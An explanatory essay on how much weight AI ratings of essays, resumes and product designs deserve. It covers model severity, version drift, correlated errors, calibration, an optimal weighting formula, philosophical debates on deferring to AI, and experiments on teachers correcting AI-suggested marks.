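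Setting the temperature to 0 removed much of the random variation but left severity almost unchanged; no model's average moved by more than 9 points. A temperature of 0 also does not guarantee the same answer twice. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used that setting to grade 180 graduate students' reports on software engineering papers, running Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b three times each. Grok's rankings of the students agreed moderately across runs, while GPT-oss's agreed poorly. The two models also agreed poorly with each other.

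Earlier work in the same chat can also change a grade. When Zhou and colleagues had Grok grade 50 of the reports in a single chat, the grades differed significantly from those it gave in separate chats. The rankings also changed, and changed again when the reports were graded in reverse order. A student's rank could therefore depend on whose work the teacher had uploaded earlier. Starting a new chat for each report avoids this.

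Rewording the rubric can even change which of two tools is stricter. Sunkavalli tested paraphrased rubrics on eleven models. The reported rank correlations imply that the new wording reversed the order in about 3 of the 55 pairs of models for the Portuguese essays and about 12 for the English ones. A tool chosen because it is stricter than another may therefore be more lenient after the rubric is revised.

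The rating scale matters most when quality is a matter of judgment. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate the same material on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models could use fractions, so changing the scale should only have multiplied the scores. This was nearly true for tasks with fairly clear answers, such as judging how close two sentences are in meaning, but ratings of the quality of summaries and chatbot replies changed much more. Some of that change may have been random, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

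Models and people agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. The material did not include student essays or resumes, so this is weak evidence for marking out of five. It is stronger evidence for keeping the same scale throughout a set of ratings.

### When the model changes

Sunkavalli also compared five older models with newer ones from the same companies, using the Brazilian essays.

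| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no consistent direction: Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. If a school used Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn and Sonnet 4.6 in the spring, its average would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Part of each change may have come from the software that runs the models, because Sunkavalli used all of them through one Amazon service. A school also can't always keep using an old version. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study, before the model had scored the English essays.

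Two of the predictions failed. Kappa (agreement with the human scores) clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, whereas Sunkavalli had expected updates to change severity but leave kappa about the same, which would make them hard to notice. Sunkavalli had also predicted that correcting for severity would change which models had the highest kappa. Some models swapped places, but by no more than chance could produce. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible.

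Severity affects average error much more. Before correction, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 183 points for Llama 3.3 and 243 for Sonnet 4.6. Correcting for each model's average difference from the human scores reduces these errors to about 180 and 153. A school that would reject Sonnet 4.6 for its raw scores might prefer it after this correction.

### Resumes and products

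Language models also disagree about resumes, even when the models come from the same company. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) had three OpenAI models judge 1,655 Japanese resumes as high or low quality. One model disagreed with the other two on 39% of the resumes, so any two models disagreed on 26% on average.

No recruiter had judged these resumes, so the results cannot show which model was right. The researchers treated each model's verdicts in turn as the correct answers and tested other models against them. GPT-5 mini was 69%, 74% or 84% "accurate", depending on which model supplied the answers. An employer should ask who or what supplied the correct answers before relying on a vendor's accuracy figure.

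In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asked the free versions of eight commercial chatbots to rate resumes from 1 to 100. Some gave almost the same score each time they rated the same resume with the name removed. The slower version of Gemini was far less consistent on the weakest resume, where the standard deviation of its scores was 29.5% of their average. Its average score for that resume also differed by nearly 30 points from the faster version's, so a recruiter who switched between the two could have changed an applicant's score without meaning to. The models date from mid-2025, and these figures may not apply to current ones.

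Consistent scores are not necessarily good ones. Webster found that several chatbots that seemed relatively unbiased could not reliably tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone about 80 is consistent and treats every group alike, but its scores don't distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

How much severity matters in hiring depends on the decision rule. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, a severe tool will produce a shorter list. If the employer interviews the top 15 out of 100, subtracting ten points from every score doesn't change who gets an interview, as long as the same version of the tool scores all the applicants. An update halfway through would put the later applicants at an advantage or disadvantage.

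The same distinction applies to the bicycle lights. The team can afford one prototype, so scores of 6, 4 and 3 would lead to the same choice as 8, 6 and 5. If the team had agreed to build only a design that scored at least 7, the harsher tool's scores would have stopped the project. Random variation between replies could matter under either rule. The 6 and the 5 could swap if the team asked again, so a single reply is poor evidence that the second design is better than the team's favourite.

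### Why agreement can mislead

An evaluator may take agreement between AI tools as confirmation, much as a patient trusts a second doctor's opinion, but how strongly it supports a rating depends on whether the tools make their mistakes independently. Language models make many correlated errors, which are mistakes that two raters tend to make on the same items and in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from five companies on 60 resumes and 30 job descriptions. Each model rated the fit of all 1,800 resume-job pairs from 1 to 10. The researchers hand-labelled 450 of these pairs and measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65, so if one model overrated an applicant, the other probably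 did too.

That figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. When the researchers misjudged a resume, every model that judged it correctly appeared to make the same error. If a third of the variance in the measured errors came from the human labels, the correlation between the models' real errors would be just under 0.5. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, where the right answers are far less open to dispute. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

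Choosing tools from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. In the resume data, two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy made a clearer difference. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted correlation between their errors rose to about 0.74. In the multiple-choice tests, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, though the companies had stated no connection between them.

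Some shared errors come from the tendencies the previous section described. If two tools both compress the scale, or both give higher ratings for length and a wide vocabulary, their errors will correlate even if the tools have nothing else in common.

Correlated errors also make one AI a poor check on another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. A recruiter who asks a second chatbot to review the first one's shortlist may be falsely reassured in the same way.

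### Applicants whom every employer rejects

If employers' tools share mistakes, an applicant whom one tool underrates may be rejected by all of them. Kim and colleagues simulated this with up to 20 firms advertising the same job. Each firm ranked the applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. Even when 20 firms used a variety of models, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). If all the firms had used the same model in the same way, 75% would have got none.

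These figures measure exclusion, which is not necessarily unfair. Twenty perfectly accurate tools would also have agreed with each other and left three-quarters of the applicants without an interview. The resumes came from three broad fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), so many applicants were from a different field than the job. Showing that shared mistakes caused the exclusion would require knowing how many of the rejected fifth were well suited to the job.

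Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the study, had argued in earlier theoretical work that a shared model benefits applicants on average. Suppose two firms have one vacancy each. With a shared tool, both rank Ana first and Ben second. Ana receives two offers and takes the job she prefers, and Ben gets the other. With different tools, one firm ranks Ana first and the other ranks Ben first. Each applicant gets one offer and takes it, even if they preferred the other firm. The firms fill both jobs either way, but only with the shared tool is Ana sure of her first choice.

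The simulations supported this. With 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, applicants who found a job ended up at firms they ranked higher when every firm used the same model. Applying widely also helped less under a shared model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

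But the average counts only applicants who found jobs. An applicant whom the shared model wrongly marks down meets the same mistake at every firm and cannot overcome it by applying to more of them. Employers also did worse when they all used one randomly chosen model, as they were less likely to hire the applicants with the highest human ratings. Employers did best when they used recent models from different companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

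### Averaging several tools

Averaging can cancel errors only where the tools differ. Suppose each tool's errors have a standard deviation of s after correction for severity, and any two tools' errors have a correlation of r. When k tools' errors are added together, the variance of the total has k terms of s², one for each tool, and k(k − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of tools. Dividing the total by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

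variance of the average = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

Adding tools reduces the second term in the final brackets but does not change r. With s = 10 and r = 0.65, three tools give a variance of 100 × (0.65 + 0.35/3), or about 76.7, and a typical error of about 8.8. The table gives the typical error for other cases.

| Correlation between errors | One tool | Three tools | Ten tools | Limit with more tools |
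|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays imply an even higher correlation. After correction for severity, the average squared error was about 25,600. Only about 4,300 of that came from random draws and differences between the models. The rest was common to all the models, which makes r about 0.83. Averaging all twelve models would reduce the typical error only from 160 points to about 147. As with the resumes, some of the common error comes from the human scores.

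Averaging may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which tool to trust. In the Chinese writing study, Jiao and colleagues averaged the scores of all ten models and compared the result with each of the two examiners' overall scores on each of the four tasks. The average had a higher kappa than the best single model in only one of these eight comparisons, but it always beat at least six of the ten models. The best model varied between tasks, and a teacher would not have known in advance which it would be, so using the average would have protected her against picking one of the worst.

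Asking one tool several times is a much weaker remedy, since it reduces only the random error. On the Brazilian essays, averaging three scores from one model would typically reduce the random part from 43 points to 25. Nova Lite's scores averaged 148 points below the human scores, and averaging a thousand attempts would not close that gap, though the result would look more dependable because it would vary less.

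Averaging repeated runs may not even help to find the weakest students. Zhou and colleagues checked how many of the 29 reports with low human grades appeared in the bottom fifth of each AI ranking. Single runs of GPT placed seven or eight of them there, and the average of three runs placed five. A random ranking would place about six. The single runs were hardly better than chance by this measure, so they contained little useful information to combine.

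Scores that a model gives in the same reply are not independent either. When it scores an essay's content, structure and grammar together, its overall assessment of the essay can affect all three, which is called the halo effect. Human raters show it too, and Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that the effect is stronger in models. Among six cheaper models, requesting each score separately roughly halved the effect.

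### What a calibration set repairs

A calibration set is a sample of items with trusted human scores. The simplest way to use one is to score the sample with the tool, calculate how far the tool's average is above or below the human average, and adjust all later scores by that difference. If a tool's marks on 30 essays average 8 below the examiners' marks, the school adds 8 to each new mark from the tool.

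Adjusting an AI tool's average score to correct for its severity takes few human-scored essays. In Sunkavalli's tests on essays outside the calibration set, this adjustment reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More essays give a better estimate of the tool's severity, but they can't remove its mistakes about particular students, which make up most of the remaining error.

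A more elaborate correction also stretches or shrinks the scale, which helps if a tool compresses its marks. It reduced the typical error to 154, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A still more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, had a larger error of 178 because it fitted accidental features of the sample. Compression appeared clearly in two of the four groups of English essays but was reversed in another, so a correction for one assignment could make scores less accurate on the next.

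Before calibration, with a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays although their human scores were high enough to pass. Calibration on 100 essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that even after calibration, none of the models is fit to make pass or fail decisions unassisted.

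A calibrated tool also takes on the standards of whoever scored the sample. Calibrating a hiring tool against recruiters' ratings may make it as strict as they are, but cannot show whether the tool or the recruiters can identify good employees.

Detecting a version change is easier because it requires no human scores. An evaluator can keep a set of old essays, resumes or product descriptions, have the AI tool score them again after an update, and compare the ratings. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time. Reliably detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

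## How much weight an AI rating deserves

An evaluator can also use the calibration set that corrects a tool's severity to estimate how far to move toward the tool's ratings. If the evaluator's rating and the AI rating are treated as imperfect measurements of the same quantity, the best estimate usually lies between them, closer to the rating from whichever rater makes smaller errors. How much closer depends on how often the two raters err together.

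### The weight that minimises error

Suppose an essay deserves a mark of T, the one that senior examiners would give. A teacher gives it T + eₕ and an AI tool gives it T + eₐ, where eₕ and eₐ are their errors. If the final mark puts a weight of w on the tool and 1 − w on the teacher, its error is weₐ + (1 − w)eₕ. Write h and a for the standard deviations of the human and AI errors, and r for the correlation between them. The expected squared error of the final mark is then

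w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Differentiating this with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest expected squared error:

w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

The teacher should aim for this weight of advice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to Bates and Granger, who proposed it in 1969 for combining pairs of forecasts.

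Suppose a teacher's errors have a standard deviation of 10 marks out of 100, a tool's have a standard deviation of 8, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then rha is 24, and the tool's weight, w, is (100 − 24)/(100 + 64 − 48), or about 0.66. If the teacher gives an essay 60 and the tool gives it 68, the final mark should be about 65. Errors in marks combined this way have a standard deviation of about 7.1, smaller than either rater's own. The teacher is less accurate than the tool, but including her mark improves the result because her errors partly cancel the tool's.

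If the correlation is 0.8 instead, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 36, so w is 1. The teacher should use the tool's mark alone, because her own adds nothing.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the AI | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

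The human rating stops being useful once r reaches a/h, which is 0.8 here. At higher correlations w exceeds 1, which would move the final mark past the tool's, away from the teacher's. No evaluator knows h, a and r precisely enough to justify that, so 1 is a sensible upper limit. Evaluators can partly control the correlation. A teacher who looks at the tool's mark before forming her own will tend to repeat its errors, which makes her mark less useful.

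### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that neither rater has a constant bias. Suppose the tool in the 0.3 case marks every essay 6 points too low and the school does not correct this. At a weight of 0.66, the bias lowers the final mark by 3.9 points and raises the typical error from 7.1 to 8.1, which is slightly worse than using the corrected tool alone. Giving the tool less weight helps little, because the error is still 7.9 at 0.5, the best weight for the uncorrected tool. The school should add the 6 points before combining the marks.

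The formula also needs values for h, a and r. A school can estimate them by comparing the teacher's and the tool's marks with the examiners' on a calibration set. Forty essays give only a rough answer, with a 95% margin of about 0.2 either side of the 0.66 weight. However, the error changes slowly near the best weight, so using 0.45 or 0.86 would raise it from 7.1 to 7.4.

This helps explain why, as Wang and colleagues report, simple averages of forecasts often beat more sophisticated weights that should do better in theory. Equal weights require no estimates, and they are exactly right when the two raters' errors are the same size, whatever the correlation between them.

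Equal weights are a poor choice when one rater is much less accurate than the other. If the tool's errors had a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.3 with the teacher's, averaging would produce a typical error of 12.4. That is larger than the teacher's own, so she would do better to ignore the tool. The bicycle-light team has no record of how accurate the AI's scores are, so it has no grounds for giving them half the weight.

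The formula also needs an agreed criterion, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the examiners' marks contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5, unrelated to the teacher's or the tool's errors. Both raters would look less accurate than they are, with apparent errors of 11.2 and 9.4, and the apparent correlation between their errors would rise to 0.46. But the formula would still give 0.66, because the examiners' errors affect both raters equally and cancel out. The weight will be wrong if the examiners share mistakes with one of the raters. If they trained alongside the teacher and reward the same mannerisms, she will look more accurate than she is, and the formula will put too little weight on the tool.

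Finally, squared error penalizes a mark ten points too high as much as one ten points too low. A school may think it worse to fail a competent student than to pass a weak one. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the best weights can change considerably when one kind of error is worse than the other.

### When to depart from the formula

The formula gives the best weight for a typical item. But a recruiter may know something about a particular applicant that the tool wasn't given, for example that the two-year gap in his resume was military service. The simplest remedy is to add the missing fact and rerun the rating. If she can't, she should adjust the rating herself, by an amount she would apply to any applicant with the same history.

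An item may also be unlike those in the calibration set. A tool tested on argumentative essays may be far less accurate on a short story. If its errors doubled to 16 while the teacher's stayed at 10, the best weight for its rating in the 0.3 case would fall from 0.66 to 0.20. But unusual work can be hard for people too, and if both raters' errors doubled, the best weight would stay at 0.66.

A visible mistake is another reason to depart from the formula. For example, a teacher might read in the tool's feedback that an essay ignores a source, when the student discusses that source on the second page. She should then disregard the rating and either get a new one or mark the essay again carefully, because the tool's mistake is not evidence that her own first mark was right.

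Disagreement alone is a weaker reason to set the formula aside than it seems. In the 0.3 case, the difference between the two marks has a standard deviation of 10.8, so gaps of ten points are routine and the formula already allows for them. A gap of 30 points would occur only about once in 200 essays if the errors follow a normal distribution. It more likely means that something has gone wrong, such as a missing page or a misread rubric, and the teacher should look for the cause before averaging the marks.

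### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether someone who learns an expert's opinion should add it to their own reasons or let it replace them. Linda Zagzebski argues that it should replace them, adapting a theory of political authority by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On her view, an authority's belief is a "preemptive" reason, meaning that the person still remembers their other reasons but no longer weighs them. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not also consider whether she is in a hurry.

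The main argument for replacing your own judgment with an AI rating is based on track records. Lackey (2018) quotes and criticises Raz's version in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a recruiter is right about 70% of applicants, a screening tool is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 38% of applicants, and the tool will be right in 63% of those disagreements. If the recruiter gives the tool's verdict extra weight but still sometimes overrules it, she will be right less often in those cases than if she had deferred. With no other information, she can match the tool's accuracy only by always following it.

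Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green in about 75% of their predictions, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey objects that other policies would do better than always deferring, such as following the authority except when its verdict is highly doubtful. But a person needs her own background knowledge to notice that a verdict is doubtful. Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous verdict can undermine an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that a patient who rejects this advice is weighing it against what she already knows, which replacement was supposed to rule out. She also points out that giving the authority's opinion overwhelming weight would produce the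 same track record as letting it replace one's own reasons, so the track record is no reason to prefer replacement.

Lackey's objections do not rule out strong deference. Hexsel defends a narrower version of the replacement view, in which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. There is also a good argument for replacement when the evaluator distrusts her own reasoning. Lackey gives the example of a man who is bad at recognising sexism and has a woman colleague who is good at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own, he may rely on the same faulty judgment. A recruiter who suspects she favours people like herself has the same problem, and deferring to a tool would help her if the tool does not share her bias.

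For ratings on a scale, the formula settles much of this dispute. Replacement means giving the AI rating a weight of 1, which is right only if r is at least a/h. If r is lower, including the less accurate evaluator still improves the result, contrary to the track-record argument. Raz's argument works for yes/no verdicts because a bare "reject" does not show how close the case was. A recruiter who has only two conflicting verdicts should side with the more accurate rater, but if she can see both underlying scores, she can combine them.

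#### Whether an AI can be an authority

Zagzebski's definition does not exclude machines. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she allows that an authority could be an object or even a strategy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites the philosopher Rico Hauswald to support the idea that some AI systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". The idea is plausible if an authority only has to be in a better position to get at the truth, and doesn't need to have beliefs or intend to communicate them.

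Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues against Hauswald that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny both that AI systems can have genuine expertise and that people have a duty to rely on highly accurate ones. These are good reasons not to call a chatbot an expert, but they have little bearing on how much weight its ratings deserve as evidence. People trust a thermometer over their own sense of temperature, although nobody can hold a thermometer accountable. Accountability does matter to the question of who should answer for the decision.

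Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues that their output should add to a person's reasons. His rule is to defer unless the question lies outside the area where the AI has been validated, the AI shows systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI probably did not consider. These conditions are close to the exceptions above, but the rule is awkward for an expert teacher who is about as accurate as the tool. She counts as a comparably reliable authority, so the rule would not require her to defer when they disagree, and it does not determine what mark she should give. Under the formula, she should average the two marks if her errors and the tool's are the same size. Lange also concludes that few current AI systems would easily meet his conditions for being an authority.

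Lackey says people should treat experts as advisers, whom they can judge partly by how clearly they explain a matter and how well they answer questions. This is risky with language models, because even a clear explanation played no part in producing the rating if the model wrote it afterward.

### Fixed formulas and expert intuition

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways to combine evidence about a person. The clinical method relies on informal human judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method uses a formal procedure such as an equation. For example, a company that interviews an applicant and gives her two tests could discuss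 the results and form an overall impression, or it could score the interview and add that to her test scores.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction across studies of human health and behaviour. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

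*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the most relevant evidence for employers. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. In each study, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, and the experts had at least the information the formula used. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

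| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance was more than 50% higher than that of intuitive judgment. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring three in ten applicants would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by combining the evidence intuitively. However, many of the samples included fewer than 100 people. When the researchers made their strictest correction for formulas that fit one sample too closely, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse.

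Experts seem to lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. A recruiter may weigh work experience heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next. Researchers can estimate the average weights behind her past ratings and apply them identically to every applicant. Kuncel and colleagues report that such a model consistently predicts better than the person it is based on. They also cite research showing that experts' insights beyond the model usually have little or no predictive value.

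In many of the pooled studies, the experts had information about the applicants that the formula didn't use, and they still made worse predictions. So having met an applicant doesn't justify overriding an AI rating. A specific fact, such as the reason for a gap in a resume, is a better justification because the recruiter can check it and treat it the same way every time.

#### Whether this supports language models

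This evidence better supports fixing the weights in advance and treating the AI rating as one of several scores to combine. It does not show that a recruiter should defer to ChatGPT. Kuncel and colleagues searched for studies published up to 2008, and they define a mechanical method as one that applies the same algorithm or formula to every applicant. A language model that reads a resume and gives an overall score is software, but like an inconsistent expert's, its score can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the applicants, or simply by chance.

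Teams with little data can do this too. Kuncel and colleagues note that an employer can set its weights from earlier research or by averaging several experts' opinions, and that predictions stay fairly accurate even when the weights are somewhat wrong. The bicycle-light team could decide that brightness, battery life and cost each count for a third, then score every design on all three, with or without AI. The method has a track record in hiring and admissions, not in product design, but it would at least stop the team from changing its standards to suit a design it already prefers.

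Critics argue that a fixed formula cannot adapt when a job changes. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of jobs have been stable for decades and that, if circumstances did change, an expert could revise the weights and still do better with the revised formula than with intuition. This reply is convincing about changes in jobs, but less so about changes in the evidence about applicants, because a well-written cover letter is weaker evidence of a person's writing ability now that a chatbot can produce one.

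*In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014), a short article for managers, recommends using an algorithm to narrow the field before people make the final choice. An employer that follows this advice should also read a random sample of the rejected applications, because the people making the final choice would otherwise never see them.

### Moral objections to deference

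#### A biased criterion

A formula can accurately predict ratings that are themselves biased. Some of the job performance data in the meta-analysis consisted of supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, a formula that predicts their ratings well will also underrate women, and it will still score well on the usual measures of accuracy. The optimal weight will likewise favour whichever rater shares the supervisors' prejudice.

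The best reply is that human evaluators learn from the same biased world and are also inconsistent. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes a version of this argument about government use of machine learning. He takes unequal errors between social groups seriously, but argues that returning to a more error-prone human process would not cure them, because the same inequality can arise there, with more mistakes overall. He adds that studies of bail algorithms have shown that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equalised between groups at once, so somebody has to choose which inequality matters most.

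An organisation can also test a formula more easily than it can test a recruiter, by changing one detail in an application and scoring it again. This is a reason to defer to a tested tool, but an untested one may apply one supervisor's prejudice to every applicant.

#### Merit and values

Two experienced teachers may disagree about an essay because one prizes originality and the other accuracy, and neither has made a measurement error. Until someone decides what the essay is for, there is no true mark T, and the errors h and a have no meaning. Product teams face the same difficulty when they compare a cheap light with a durable one. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed human judgment with machines do not fully consider.

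A defender of mechanical methods can answer that people should settle questions of value when they write the rubric. If originality counts for 30% of the mark, it does so for every student, and anyone who objects can dispute the figure. A teacher who decides essay by essay may value originality more in students she likes. This argument is strong when the rubric covers the case, but it fails when work is good in a way nobody anticipated, such as an essay that shows the question rests on a mistake. The fair response then is for a person to revise the rubric and apply the revision to everyone. An AI tool can help apply it, but its accuracy under the old rubric is not evidence of what the new one should reward.

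Huq concedes part of this objection. He says that someone subject to an algorithmic decision on a matter of "normative reasoning" may have a legitimate complaint, although the complaint is about the choice of method rather than accuracy. Deferring to an AI rating is therefore easier to justify on whether an applicant has the advertised qualifications than on whether those were the right qualifications to ask for.

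#### Reasons and an answerable decision-maker

A rejected applicant may want to know why, and to put her case to someone who can change the result. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a reliable colleague who gave her the diagnosis but none of the test results or reasoning. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey argues that she should not state it flatly as his doctor, because she cannot answer his questions. A teacher who passes on an AI mark without reading the essay is in the same position, however accurate the tool is.

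Huq doubts that such concerns support a general right to a human decision. He examines accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning and the wider effects on society, and finds that none of them justifies the right. He observes that American criminal defendants usually take part through lawyers, and argues that the law protects their freedom to choose a representative more than personal involvement for its own sake. He also thinks that transparency does not meaningfully separate machines from people, because human minds are opaque too. He would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

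His opening examples show the risks of trusting automated tools too little and too much. Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from the community, and the human method that replaced it found far fewer. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it.

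Taylor needed a person with the authority and time to correct the mistake, which is different from needing a person to make the original decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right could meet much of the demand for an answerable decision-maker and still let an AI rating weigh heavily in the first decision. It would do little for an applicant who never learns that a tool rejected her, and it would achieve nothing if the person hearing the challenge simply ran the tool again.

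Huq wrote mainly about the state, which can imprison people or withhold their benefits. Schools and employers have less power, but a grade or a rejection can still affect someone's prospects, and students especially need reasons so they can improve. A teacher can give a tool's rating two-thirds of the weight and still meet her obligation to the student if she has read the essay, can explain the mark using the rubric and is willing to change it. The bicycle-light team is rating designs, which don't need an explanation, so its reasons for limiting its deference are almost entirely about accuracy and what it wants the product to be.

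## How people respond to the AI ratings they are shown

People may give an AI rating more or less weight than it deserves. Researchers can measure this weight, called the weight of advice, by asking someone for a rating, showing them the AI's rating, and then asking for a final rating. If a recruiter gives an applicant 60 out of 100, sees an AI rating of 80 and settles on 75, the recruiter has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's rating, so the weight of advice is 0.75.

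Whether a weight of 0.75 on the tool's rating is too much depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose the recruiter's own errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 with the tool's. That weight cuts her typical error from 10 to 7.2 if the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 8, but raises it to 15.9 if they have a standard deviation of 20.

An average weight of advice can also hide what individuals did. If half the recruiters adopt the AI rating and the other half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if they had all moved halfway. The measure also becomes erratic when a person's first rating is close to the AI rating. For example, someone who moves from 60 to 64 after seeing a 62 has a weight of 2.

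Few evaluators record their own rating before seeing the AI's, and the main experiments on grading, hiring and screening new ventures did not collect one either. They compared the decisions people made when shown different labels or recommendations, which shows how much the advice changed a group's decisions but not how much it changed any one person's.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark, and whether it matters where they think the mark came from. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece looked at one student's exercise in their own field. It had five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer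 was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, and then asked what mark the exercise deserved.

The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points away from it.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
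|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 22%, or 0.3 points, after adjustment for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. Without that adjustment, the difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the researchers detected no difference between the labels. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 points in one direction to 0.4 in the other, so an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions remains possible. An analysis that combined both cases found a significant difference between the two cases.

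Teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. With the "colleague" label, nearly half of the three-point error remained when the mark was too harsh, and almost two-thirds when it was too lenient. With the AI label, about another tenth of the original error remained when the mark was too harsh. Most of the failure to correct these marks was therefore not due to the AI label.

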